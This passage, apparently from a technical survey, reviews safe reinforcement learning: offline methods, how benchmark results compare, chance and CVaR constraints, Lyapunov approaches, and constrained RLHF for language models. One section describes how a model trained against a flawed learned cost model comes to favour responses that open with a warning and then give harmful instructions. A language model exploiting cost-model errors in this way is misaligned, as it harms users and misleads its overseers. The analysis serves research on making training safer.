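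CDT relabels episodes to prepare for requests for a combination of reward and cost that no recorded episode achieved. Suppose the target is a reward of 100 with a cost of 10, and the best episode within that cost earned 80 with a cost of 8. CDT adds a copy of that episode with every reward target raised by 20 and every cost target raised by 2, so the network learns to follow the best safe example when no recorded episode matches the request.

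FISOR (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) estimates whether some policy could avoid every future violation from a given state, without using a multiplier or the user's limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea and explains it in detail. Each state has a hazard of −1 if it has no cost and 25 if it does. A critic learns the largest hazard still to come if the agent chooses the safest recorded actions. Where this value is zero or less, the policy learns to earn reward, and elsewhere it learns only to reduce the hazard. The policy is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action over several steps.

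### The 2023 results

Liu and colleagues published results for 23 of the tasks. They also tested behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy recorded actions. One version was trained on all episodes and the other only on those that met the limit.

| Method | Tasks within the limit, of 23 | Average cost, Safety-Gymnasium | Average cost, Bullet | Average cost, MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
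| Copying all episodes | 6 | 2.30 | 3.35 | 2.09 |
| Copying safe episodes | 19 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 1.20 |
| CDT | 13 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.59 |
| CPQ | 11 | 3.15 | 1.03 | 0.05 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 7 | 2.88 | 3.70 | 1.01 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 7 | 2.06 | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| COptiDICE | 7 | 1.54 | 2.86 | 2.22 |

The two Lagrangian methods met the cost limit in seven tasks, only one more than a method that ignores cost. Copying safe episodes met the limit most often but earned less reward, averaging 0.27 on Safety-Gymnasium compared with 0.48 for CDT. CPQ's costs were around ten times the limit when a car had to press buttons and almost zero in MetaDrive, where its average reward was below that of the worst recorded episode.

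Liu and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to inaccurate cost estimates. A small error in estimated reward rarely matters in ordinary offline learning, but under a cost limit, a small error in estimated cost can make the policy unsafe or needlessly cautious. CPQ and BCQ-Lagrangian were also especially sensitive to dataset size.

CDT's failures, by contrast, were mostly in the navigation tasks, where the agent must get around random obstacles or buttons. It met the cost limit in only 3 of these 12 tasks, but in 10 of the 11 others. The layout of the navigation tasks changes in every episode, so an episode may have had a low cost only because the hazards were out of the way, and a network that copies such an episode learns nothing about avoiding them.

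Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, quote a theorem that shows how much this kind of imitation depends on predictable outcomes. With rewards of 0 or 1 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the theorem guarantees that the lost reward is less than the maximum possible total only if fewer than one step in 4,000 has an unexpected outcome.

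### O3SRL: choosing the multiplier by trial

With O3SRL, Chemingui and colleagues show that a multiplier can work much better than the 2023 results suggest. O3SRL trains the policy with TD3+BC, an offline learner that favours actions with a high value under the critic while staying close to the recorded actions. The multiplier λ takes one of five values from 0 to 5. Every ten training steps, the bandit algorithm updates the probability of each value and draws the next one. It lowers the probability of values that gave a high penalised return, because the multiplier is chosen to minimise that return.

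The algorithm takes these returns from the offline learner's own estimates, so O3SRL still chooses λ from estimated costs. Its convergence theorem covers an average over all the policies from training, but the experiments deploy the last one.

With a cost limit of 5 on the eight Bullet tasks, O3SRL was the only one of nine methods whose average cost was within the limit on every task. FISOR met the limit on six. In a second test on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 10, O3SRL met the limit on six and FISOR on four.

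However, an average over three runs is weak evidence of safety. On one of the eight tasks, a drone running along a corridor, O3SRL's normalised cost was 0.68 with a standard deviation of 1.18. Costs can't be negative, so three runs can produce these figures only if two had almost no cost and the third had about twice the limit. A user who had trained only one of these three policies would have had a one in three chance of getting the unsafe one.

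### QPT: a transformer with two critics

The method of Hu and colleagues, QPT, keeps CDT's transformer and adds a reward critic and a cost critic. Its training loss is

imitation error − α₁ × estimated reward + α₂ × estimated cost

The user sets the two weights, which the program scales to the size of the critics' estimates. This is meant to let the policy combine good parts of different episodes, which pure imitation does poorly. At deployment, the transformer proposes 50 actions by slightly varying the reward target. QPT discards actions whose estimated cost exceeds the remaining allowance, then takes the one with the highest estimated reward from those left.

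QPT met a cost limit of 10 in all 38 tasks. On the one-legged Hopper robot, the transformer with relabelled episodes had a reward of 0.54 and a cost of 0.65. Adding only the reward critic during training raised these to 0.85 and 0.99, while adding only the cost critic lowered them to 0.15 and 0.22. The complete method had a reward of 0.88 and a cost of 0.45.

Two details of the algorithm as printed make costs look lower than they are. QPT trains two cost critics and uses the lower estimate, which is cautious for rewards but optimistic for costs. It also compares a discounted cost estimate with an undiscounted allowance. With γ = 0.99, a policy with a total cost of 50 over 1,000 steps could therefore pass an allowance of 10. The accompanying theorem doesn't address either problem, because it assumes the critics make the right actions more likely.

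### FOCAL: a faster policy guided by feasibility

FOCAL, by Keswani and colleagues, keeps FISOR's hazard critic but replaces the diffusion model with a network that produces an action in one pass. It also changes how the policy learns from the critics. FISOR copies recorded actions with weights that grow exponentially with their estimated advantage, so a moderate error in the estimate can make a few actions dominate training. FOCAL instead shifts each action slightly in the direction the critic rates as better, with a term that keeps it near the recorded action.

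FOCAL follows only the reward critic in states it estimates to be feasible and only the hazard critic in states it estimates to be infeasible, so it needs no weight to trade reward against cost. At deployment, it generates 16 candidate actions, which vary less when the agent is close to danger. It removes those with an estimated hazard above zero and takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward.

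FOCAL and FISOR both met the limits in all 26 tasks that Keswani and colleagues tested. FOCAL earned more reward on average in Safety-Gymnasium (0.47 against 0.33) and Bullet (0.54 against 0.39), but in MetaDrive FISOR earned slightly more and had a much lower cost. FOCAL was also faster, taking 1.43 seconds to run 1,000 steps of a walking task, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR.

The hazard critic still makes many mistakes. In three Bullet tasks, Keswani and colleagues found that it had classified the chosen action as feasible in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that preceded a violation later in the episode. They acknowledge that FOCAL therefore can't guarantee safety in each state, although its average cost met the limit.

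Training only on cautious episodes kept the policies safe but lowered their reward. When FOCAL trained on only the 20% of episodes with the lowest cost, its cost stayed at zero in all three tasks tested, but its reward fell from 0.83 to 0.27 on Hopper and from 0.81 to 0.46 on Ant.

### The same methods, different scores

The next table shows the number of tasks in which each method met the limit in the three recent comparisons. The first column is from Chemingui and colleagues, the second from Hu and colleagues, and the third from Keswani and colleagues, who set a limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere.

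| Method | 8 tasks, limit 5 | 38 tasks, limit 10 | 26 tasks, limit 5 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying safe episodes | 1 | 37 | – |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 1 | – | – |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | – | 15 | 1 |
| COptiDICE | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| CDT | 2 | 23 | 10 |
| CPQ | 5 | 27 | 12 |
| FISOR | 6 | 33 | 26 |
| New method | 8 (O3SRL) | 38 (QPT) | 26 (FOCAL) |

Every new method comes first, or joint first, in the paper that introduces it. The older methods' results vary between comparisons by more than the different cost limits alone can explain. On the MetaDrive task with the easiest road and least traffic, BCQ-Lagrangian had a reward of 0.09 and a total cost of about 9 in the second comparison, but a reward of 0.99 and a cost of 70 in the third.

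Some of the scores in the second comparison may not be for the stated limit. Its figures for BCQ-Lagrangian, CPQ and COptiDICE on the four button-pressing tasks are identical to those from 2023, which were averages over three looser limits.

Copying safe episodes, the simplest method, was QPT's strongest competitor on safety and met the limit in 37 tasks. QPT's main advantage is therefore higher reward, mostly in MetaDrive, where it averaged 0.71 against 0.36. With a limit of 5, however, copying safe episodes failed in seven of the eight Bullet tasks, possibly because a stricter limit leaves fewer recorded episodes to copy.

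### A check that offline users do not have

All these scores, like those of Le and colleagues, come from running the finished policies in a simulator, which a user with only logged data can't do. The benchmark shows how well a method can work on these tasks, but a hospital or factory can't tell from it whether its own policy fails.

Researchers also use simulator scores to choose settings. Hu and colleagues write that they reported the configuration with the highest reward among those with a cost below 1. If there were none, they reported the one with the lowest cost. They applied this rule to every method, which makes the comparison fairer but makes all the scores look better than they should. Suppose a policy's true cost is 10% over the limit and its measured cost has a standard error of 15% of the limit. The policy will then appear safe about one time in four. If ten configurations all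 have this true cost, there is roughly a 95% chance that at least one appears safe. Thirteen of QPT's 38 costs are between 0.9 and 1 and none is higher, which is the pattern this kind of selection would produce.

Chemingui and colleagues point out that choosing a good fixed λ would normally require trial runs in the environment, which an offline method isn't supposed to need. But O3SRL's safety also depends on its settings, and only simulator runs revealed which values worked. When the largest possible λ was 2 instead of 5, O3SRL exceeded the cost limit in five of the eight tasks, and the circling drone's cost was 13 times the limit. Updating λ after every 100 training steps instead of 10 raised that drone's cost from 0.23 to 4.87.

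FOCAL best addresses this objection because it uses the same settings for all 26 tasks, but Keswani and colleagues chose the number of candidate actions after comparing simulator scores on five of them. A stricter test would choose every setting using one group of tasks and report results only for another.

### What the scores mean for learned multipliers

The results for BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian show that staying close to the data and adjusting λ are not enough when the cost estimates are poor, even if λ is adjusted with the PID rule that stabilized online training.

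O3SRL does better, but its safety seems to come largely from a range of penalties that errs on the high side, rather than from finding the right multiplier. An accurate multiplier would bring the cost up to the limit whenever a higher cost would earn more reward. O3SRL's average cost was less than a quarter of the limit in seven of the eight Bullet tasks. In the drone-circling task, relaxing the limit from 5 to 40 raised its reward from 0.49 to 0.65, so the stricter limit did restrict it, yet its cost under that stricter limit was only 23% of what was allowed. Erring on the high side is a sensible precaution when cost estimates are unreliable, but it gives up the precise control that makes multipliers attractive online.

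Adjusting λ may add little under a strict limit. Chemingui and colleagues also trained the same drone with each of the five penalties held fixed. With a limit of 5, the second-largest penalty gave no cost and a reward of 0.47, almost the same as O3SRL's. The third-largest gave a reward of 0.55 but a cost of 2.47 times the limit. An offline user would have only estimated costs to tell the two policies apart.

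## Whether expected cost is the right quantity to limit

All the main methods so far, online and offline, limit the expected cost. Suppose two policies each have an expected cost of 1 per episode, and the estimates are perfect. One always has a cost of 1, while the other has a cost of 0 in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the remaining one. Both satisfy a limit of 1. If the riskier policy earns slightly more reward, primal-dual methods, RCPO and CPO all favour it.

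Whether that is a mistake depends on what the cost measures. If it measures motor wear, the two policies wear out motors equally fast. But if it counts the steps a robot spends in contact with a person, brushing against someone once per episode is very different from pinning someone down for 100 steps.

Rare costs are also hard to measure. In a batch of 30 episodes, the risky policy has a 74% chance of incurring no cost, so a primal-dual learner would usually lower its penalty. The table compares the two policies on stricter measures.

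| Measure | Steady policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of a cost of 50 or more | 0 | 1% |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 1 | 20 |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of episodes | 1 | 100 |

### Limiting the probability of a bad episode

A chance constraint sets a threshold C for an episode's total cost and limits the probability of reaching it:

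P(total cost ≥ C) ≤ β

With C = 50 and β = 0.005, the steady policy passes and the risky one fails. A stricter limit on expected cost could also keep the probability of reaching C at or below β. If costs are never negative, that probability is at most the expected cost divided by C, so an expected cost of 0.25 or less is enough. But that limit would also reject the steady policy, whose cost never comes near 50.

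The right action now depends on the cost so far, since an agent that has used 45 of its 50 units should be more careful than one that has used none. Chow and colleagues therefore add the remaining allowance to the state. The allowance starts at C and falls by the cost of each step, and the agent receives a penalty of λ if the allowance is zero or less when the episode ends. The expected penalty is λ times the probability of a bad episode, so a chance constraint is a limit on expected cost in the problem with this larger state, and primal-dual methods still apply.

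After each episode, λ rises by η(1 − β) if the episode was bad and falls by ηβ if it wasn't. With β = 0.01, one bad episode raises λ as much as 99 good ones lower it. Estimating such a small probability takes a lot of data. Even after 1,000 episodes, an estimate of 1% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. A cost of 5,000 also counts the same as a cost of 50 if both exceed the threshold.

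### Limiting the average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes severity into account. It is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. If Z is the total cost of an episode, then

CVaR = min over ν of ν + E[max(0, Z − ν)] / α

The best ν is the cost at which the worst fraction begins. The algorithm learns ν along with the policy and λ, and the state includes how much of ν is left.

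Chow and colleagues tested both kinds of limit on an agent that decides when to buy goods whose price doubles or halves at random. The agent minimised its average cost. One version also had to keep the probability of a cost of 3 or more to at most 5%, and another had to keep the average of the worst 5% of costs to at most 3. The table shows their actor-critic results.

| Limit | Average cost | 95th percentile | Average of worst 5% |
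|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.113 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| On probability | 1.817 | 2.300 | 4.006 |
| On the worst 5% | 1.343 | 1.290 | 2.208 |

The limit on probability brought the 95th percentile below 3, but the worst cases had higher costs than with no limit. The CVaR limit lowered those costs by a third and raised the average cost by 21%. The agent stayed well below the limit of 3, so part of that increase came from more caution than the limit required. Chow and colleagues attribute this to a local optimum. They sampled 500,000 episodes of a problem with at most 20 time steps.

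CVaR also undermines guarantees for mixture policies. A policy whose cost is always 20 and the risky policy both have a CVaR of 20 at the 5% level. Choosing between them with equal probability gives a CVaR of 28, so a mixture of two feasible policies can exceed the limit. The proof that the duality gap is zero assumes that mixing policies averages their constraint values, so it doesn't carry over to CVaR unless the designer fixes ν in advance.

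### TRC: a trust region for the worst cases

Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, put a CVaR limit into CPO's trust-region update. They assume that the discounted total cost follows a bell curve, so CVaR depends only on the mean and the standard deviation σ:

CVaR ≈ J_C + kσ

For the worst 12.5% of episodes, the fraction they use, k is about 1.65. An extra critic learns the expected square of the total cost, S, which has its own Bellman equation:

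S(s) = E[c² + 2γcV_C(s′) + γ²S(s′)]

Subtracting the square of the mean from the second moment gives the variance. TRC then updates the policy as CPO does, including the recovery steps, but uses the predicted CVaR in place of the predicted cost.

The assumption saves data because every episode helps estimate the tail, but rare disasters don't follow a bell curve. The risky policy has a standard deviation of about 10. For its worst 12.5% of episodes, the formula gives a CVaR of 17, while the true value is 8. For the worst 1%, it gives 28, while the true value is 100.

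In Safety Gym's goal task with the Point robot, TRC had 0.003 violations per step and CPO had 0.020. Kim and Oh then trained policies in simulation for a real wheeled robot and ran each one ten times. TRC had no collisions, while CPO hit an obstacle in four of the ten runs. WCSAC, which limits CVaR with a multiplier, also had no collisions but earned a negative reward.

Ten runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. CPO's violation rate on the real robot was 0.276, more than ten times the loosest limit Kim and Oh tried for it. Because CPO exceeded its limit, the result doesn't show that a properly enforced limit on expected cost would have been unsafe.

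### A limit in every state

Expected cost can also meet the limit overall while exceeding it in some situations. Suppose a robot starts in an empty room or a crowded one with equal probability, and its expected cost is 0 in the empty room and 2 in the crowded one. The overall expected cost is 1, which meets a limit of 1, even though the expected cost in the crowded room is twice the limit.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to be safe at every step. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the cost value V_C(s) must be zero for every possible starting state s.

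A single multiplier applies the same penalty in both rooms, which may make the robot too cautious in the empty one and too careless in the crowded one. A separate multiplier for each state avoids this:

λ(s) ← max(0, λ(s) + ρV_C(s))

The penalty now rises only in states where the policy is unsafe. A robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states, so a neural network takes the state as input and outputs that state's multiplier.

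An earlier method trained this network by gradient ascent on its weights, and training oscillated. The penalty lags behind the policy, as it does with a single multiplier. The network also generalises between states, so it can penalise safe states near a hazard, and it can lose a penalty that is still needed.

Gradient ascent also distorts the size of each update. Suppose λ = e^w for a single weight w, the violation is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1. The direct update adds 0.05 to λ whatever its current value. A gradient step on w raises λ from 10 to 16.5, but from 0.1 to only 0.1005.

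Zhang and colleagues' method, ALaM, adds a quadratic penalty to the policy's objective, so the policy responds to a violation before the multiplier has adjusted. It also calculates the direct update for each sampled state and trains the network to match the results by regression.

They prove convergence to the best feasible policy, assuming the networks are exact and the reward return is concave in the policy. The earlier example of two successive "advance" decisions shows how easily concavity fails.

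In their tests, Zhang and colleagues relaxed the limit from zero to a cost value of 0.1 to prevent excessive caution. With γ = 0.99, this limit allows a 10% chance of an immediate unsafe step, or an unsafe step that is certain to happen about 230 steps ahead.

On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, ALaM had the best balance of reward and cost among the methods tested, and it trained much more steadily than the earlier multiplier network. Replacing regression with gradient ascent made the oscillations worse. But the comparison used total cost per episode, so it doesn't show whether the agents were safe in every state.

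### Turning a total into limits on single actions

Designers sometimes want to limit the total cost. For example, a limit on the total energy of a robot's collisions lets the robot brush against a wall but not ram it. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) keeps the limit on the total and derives from it a limit on the agent's choice in each state.

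They use a Lyapunov function, which in control theory tracks the energy a system loses as it runs. Here L(s) is the cost allowance in state s. It may be at most d at the start, and in every state the policy must satisfy

c(s) + E[L(s′)] ≤ L(s)

The cost of this step plus the expected allowance at the next one must not exceed the current allowance. Adding these inequalities over an episode shows that the expected total cost is at most d.

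The Lyapunov method needs a feasible starting policy. Suppose an episode has ten steps, the limit is 5 and the starting policy has an expected cost of 3. Dividing the unused 2 units evenly gives 0.2 per step. In each state, taking one action from the new policy and then returning to the starting policy may raise the expected cost by at most 0.2, so the new policy's expected total cost is at most 5. This avoids CPO's prediction error because the 0.2 limit applies in every state, including those that only the new policy reaches.

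This makes the method conservative. A shortcut that adds 1 to the cost in a single state would bring the total to only 4, but the first update limits its probability to 0.2. The algorithm then redistributes the remaining allowance, starting from the new policy. The probability rises to 0.38, then 0.54, and reaches 1 after seven updates.

With exact calculations, every update keeps the policy feasible and never makes it perform worse. But finding the best policy is guaranteed only if the starting policy is close to it, which is hard to check without knowing the best policy.

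Chow and colleagues tested the method in a 25-by-25 grid where the agent was allowed to cross obstacles at most five times on average. With known dynamics, their policy-iteration method stayed within this limit and performed well at every obstacle density. More conservative methods also stayed within the limit but barely improved on the starting policy. The Lagrangian method was usually close to optimal but began to exceed the limit as obstacles became denser.

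Chow, Nachum and colleagues extended the approach to continuous actions in *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*. One version averages the limits over sampled states, and they show that CPO without its line search is a special case of it. Another adds a safety layer, which changes each proposed action as little as possible to meet the limit. Suppose the old policy drives at speed 1, the new one proposes speed 2, and each extra unit of speed adds 0.5 to the expected cost. If the cost may rise by at most 0.2, the layer reduces the speed to 1.4. The layer in effect calculates a multiplier for each state instead of learning one.

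This approach can reuse old experience, which CPO can't easily do. But Chow and colleagues acknowledge that it has no provable guarantee with neural networks, and every method ended above the cost limit in their simulated navigation test. They also ran one of the learned policies on a real 150-kilogram robot, which drove 500 metres through an office and avoided the people in its path.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) applies a Lyapunov function to the probability of staying safe. The method gradually expands the set of states from which the agent can operate safely, but for large problems the paper uses a Lagrangian method.

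### Whether a limit only moves the specification problem

All these methods assume that the cost function measures the right harm. A common objection to constrained reinforcement learning is that designers who can't write a correct reward may not be able to write a correct cost either. If they leave a hazard out of the cost, the agent can stay within its limit and still be dangerous.

Even a simple requirement leaves a choice of which quantity to limit. To make the simulated HalfCheetah robot run smoothly, Chow and colleagues limited its speed. They considered limiting its joint torque instead, but it was unclear how that would control speed. Tessler and colleagues limited the same robot's torque to make its motors last longer.

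Ray and colleagues accept that constraints don't solve this problem but argue that they help. One reason is that safety requirements usually saturate, meaning extra safety brings little benefit beyond some point. A robot that already keeps a safe distance from people gains little by moving further away, so it makes more sense to require a certain level of safety than to maximise it.

This argument concerns the form of the requirement, and experiments can't settle it. It is persuasive for distances and motor wear, but for serious injuries the only obvious saturation point is zero, where multipliers work badly. Saturation also doesn't determine which quantity to limit, since the steady and risky policies have the same expected cost.

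Ray and colleagues also point out that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can learn costs too. They conjecture that learning rewards and costs separately makes safety requirements easier to learn, because dividing behaviour into "dos" and "don'ts" narrows the search. In support, they note that algorithms generally need less data when they exploit a problem's structure. Safety Gym doesn't test the conjecture, because its designers wrote all the costs by hand.

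Their third claim, that costs transfer between tasks better than rewards, is also a conjecture. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for another, but a rule against hitting people applies to both. Safety Gym uses the same kinds of cost in all three of its tasks, which shows that a designer can reuse a hand-written cost, but not that a learned cost would still detect harm in a new task. The limit may not transfer either, because allowing 25 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode is much stricter than allowing 25 in a 100-step episode.

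The experiments support the narrower claim that an adjustable multiplier can often bring a given cost close to a chosen level without tuning the penalty by hand. They don't test what happens when the cost function leaves out a hazard.

Stricter limits also require the designer to specify more. A limit on expected cost needs one number, while a chance constraint needs a threshold and a probability, and CVaR needs a limit and a fraction of episodes. These choices can determine whether a policy passes. With a threshold of 50, the risky policy passes if the permitted probability is 1% and fails if it is 0.5%.

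## Language-model training with a learned cost

Ray and colleagues suggested that designers could learn costs from human judgements, as they already did with rewards. Researchers have since done this with language models. A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Whether a response does harm depends on its meaning, so nobody can write the cost as a simple formula like Safety Gym's count of unsafe contacts.

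Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) already used a learned reward. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. But a refusal to help with a crime is both harmless and unhelpful, so an annotator who gives a single verdict has to decide on their own how to weigh harmlessness against helpfulness.

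*BeaverTails* (2023) trained a language model with PPO-Lagrangian, using separate reward and cost models. Later that year, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues) developed the approach into a procedure with repeated rounds of human judgement.

### Separate judgements of help and harm

Each round of Safe RLHF has four steps:

1. Sample three to six responses to each prompt from the current model.
2. Have crowdworkers label a response harmful if it poses a risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation or self-harm. They then rank the responses twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness.
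3. Fit a reward model R to the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model C to the harm rankings and labels.
4. Train the language model with PPO on R − λC, and adjust λ.

Both models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of being chosen. The probability that people find response y to prompt x more harmful than y′ is

σ(C(x, y) − C(x, y′))

where σ is the logistic function. Adding 5 to every cost leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't show whether a model meets a limit. The labels fix the scale. Training pushes the cost of harmful responses above zero and that of harmless ones below it, which makes zero a natural limit.

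The reward and cost arrive only after the last token, so a whole response works like a single decision. A KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, its own version from before the round. The multiplier follows the rule

log λ ← log λ + αλ(J_C − d)

where α is a step size and J_C is a moving average of the cost model's scores. This is a gradient step on the logarithm of λ, which has the same drawback as training a multiplier network by gradient ascent: a multiplier that has fallen low is slow to recover.

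### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, which is now many generations out of date. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The cost limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful before training and 2.45% after three rounds. In human comparisons, the model's Elo rating, a score computed from head-to-head results, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. A lead of 364 points corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

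These gains came partly from the new prompts and judgements, so they don't isolate the effect of the multiplier. A separate, more informative test compared the adjusted multiplier with seven fixed penalties from 0.01 to 100. Penalties of 0.5 or less and 5 or more sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness to the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 did better, but the adjusted multiplier gave a better combination of the two. GPT-4 was the only judge in this test.

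*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that take images as well as text.

### Fresh responses, fixed judgements

Safe RLHF is only partly online. The current model generates new responses throughout training, so the method can estimate the average cost for the multiplier update without off-policy evaluation. But no one reads those responses before the next round, so their costs come from a model fitted to a fixed set of human judgements, mostly of earlier models' responses.

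Suppose the cost model gives −2 to responses that open with a warning and then give harmful instructions, although people would label them harmful. These responses are more useful to the person asking than a refusal, so training favours them. The average learned cost stays below zero, so λ falls. This is the same problem as the unrecorded shortcut, except that here the error persists even after the learner has produced thousands of such responses, because the cost model gives each new one the same mistaken score.

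Such mistakes are common enough to matter. The first round's cost model classified 95.62% of test responses correctly, but the second and third rounds' models were right only about 85% of the time. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) scales the reward and cost objectives carefully, partly to stop models from producing meaningless text that scores well.

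The KL penalty limits the problem by keeping the model's responses similar to those people have judged. New rounds of judgement can correct the errors, but they are expensive, and many later experiments instead reuse published cost models, along with any errors in them. For example, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains Pythia-70m, which has only 70 million parameters, against a cost model that Dai and colleagues built from their three rounds in 2023.

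### Solving for the multiplier before training

Changing λ during training means training a large model against a moving target. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, find λ first and then train once. They can do this because the KL penalty, with weight β, gives every λ a single best reply:

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y)) / β)

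The dual function then has an explicit formula:

g(λ) = β E_x[log E_y[exp((R(x, y) − λ(C(x, y) − d)) / β)]], with y from the reference model π_ref

The KL penalty has the same role as entropy in the fast/slow example. If the reference model goes fast half the time and β = 0.1, the dual function is minimized at λ = 1.085, where the best policy goes fast with probability p = 0.3, as before. Finding this λ requires only scored responses from the reference model.

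Huang and colleagues used 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They state the limit as a required improvement over the reference model, so adding a constant to every cost makes no difference. For the final training they use direct preference optimization, or DPO. Rearranging the formula for the best reply with λ = 0 gives

R(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x

A language model's probabilities can be used in place of a reward model, and supervised learning on pairs of responses can replace PPO. Here the pairs are labelled according to R − λC.

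With Alpaca-7B, the predicted safety improvements closely matched the measured ones across a range of limits, though both came from the same cost model. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, the new method gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and safety than Safe RLHF or DPO trained for either goal alone.

The calculation can miss rare responses. A response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is absent from 88% of samples of 128 responses, but it may dominate the average inside the logarithm when β is small. Huang and colleagues prove that errors in the learned cost cause a constraint violation of at most the same order, but they measure those errors on the reference model's responses. They also assume that the true optimum is feasible under the learned cost. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) object in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* that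 this assumption is hard to verify.

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) introduces SACPO, which trains for reward first and safety second, or the reverse. In theory the order makes no difference, because the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian for a given multiplier is the reference policy multiplied by an exponential factor for reward and another for safety, then normalized. But Wei and colleagues point out that SACPO's guarantee assumes the optimal multiplier is known, and that the error from using another value can be unbounded.

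Their own method, PD-DPO, alternates between λ and DPO-style training, and needs no cost model. If π_r is a model trained for reward alone, dividing its formula by that of π_λ gives

C(x, y) = (β/λ) log(π_r(y|x) / π_λ(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x

Human comparisons of harm can then train π_λ directly. Wei and colleagues bound the loss of reward and the constraint violation in terms of errors in learning the preferences. The basic version of their method still needs data with good coverage, but another version removes this requirement by collecting new comparisons and favouring unfamiliar responses. They report a strong trade-off between reward and cost on Alpaca-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

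Other work changes different parts of the procedure. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) adds optimistic steps to both updates because people deploy the last iterate. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off during text generation.

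### Asking people at every update

In April 2026, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, removed both learned models. Their first algorithm follows NPG-PD, the natural-gradient method of Ding and colleagues, but gets its advantages and cost measurements from people. Each update has four steps:

1. From every state, and from every state with each possible first action, run the current policy for H steps.
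2. Ask M people which of two runs is more helpful and which is more harmless.
3. Convert their answers into advantages. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if 73% prefer the run that began with action a, its return is higher by log(0.73/0.27), or about 1.
4. Ask people whether separate runs are harmless, and use the answers to update λ.

Theorem 3.1 covers the averages over T updates. The shortfall in reward and the violation of the limit are both at most of order

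1/√T + L√(log M / M) + γ^H / (1 − γ)

The first term is the usual optimisation error. The second comes from asking only M people, and the third from stopping each run after H steps. With γ = 0.9 and H = 80, the third term is only about 0.002.

For the second term to shrink as fast as the first, M must grow like T log T, so 10,000 updates would require about 92,000 people per comparison, ignoring constants. L measures how strongly an error in the share of votes affects the estimated difference in return. When nearly everyone prefers the same run, a tiny error in the share causes a large error in the difference. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.9, returns can differ by almost 10, which makes L about 22,000.

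The theorem also assumes strict feasibility and a known formula linking returns to people's choices. Like the original NPG-PD result, it gives no bound for the final policy.

This algorithm has to visit every state, so nobody could run it on a language model, which has a state for every possible text. A second algorithm avoids this by shifting all the policy's parameters in a random direction and asking people to compare runs from before and after the shift. After T updates, its optimisation error is of order D/T^(1/4), where D is the number of state-action pairs. With D = 40, D/T^(1/4) falls below 1 only after about 2.6 million updates.

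Liu and colleagues tested both algorithms on a random problem with ten states and four actions, using simulated people as judges. With the first algorithm, most of the gain in reward came from raising M from 16 to 64, and the constraint violation hardly depended on M. The second algorithm converged much more slowly. Liu and colleagues leave tests on language models to future work.

### A test before acceptance

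Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the Seldonian framework to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains on one set of prompts with a stricter limit:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ d

K depends on the confidence level, the batch size and the number of test prompts. The finished language model then answers a separate set of prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. The method accepts the language model only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit.

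This test is much easier to pass than the one for recorded episodes, because the evaluator uses the new model's own answers and doesn't have to reweight another model's. With 4,000 test prompts and a standard deviation of 8, the margin at 90% confidence is only about 0.16.

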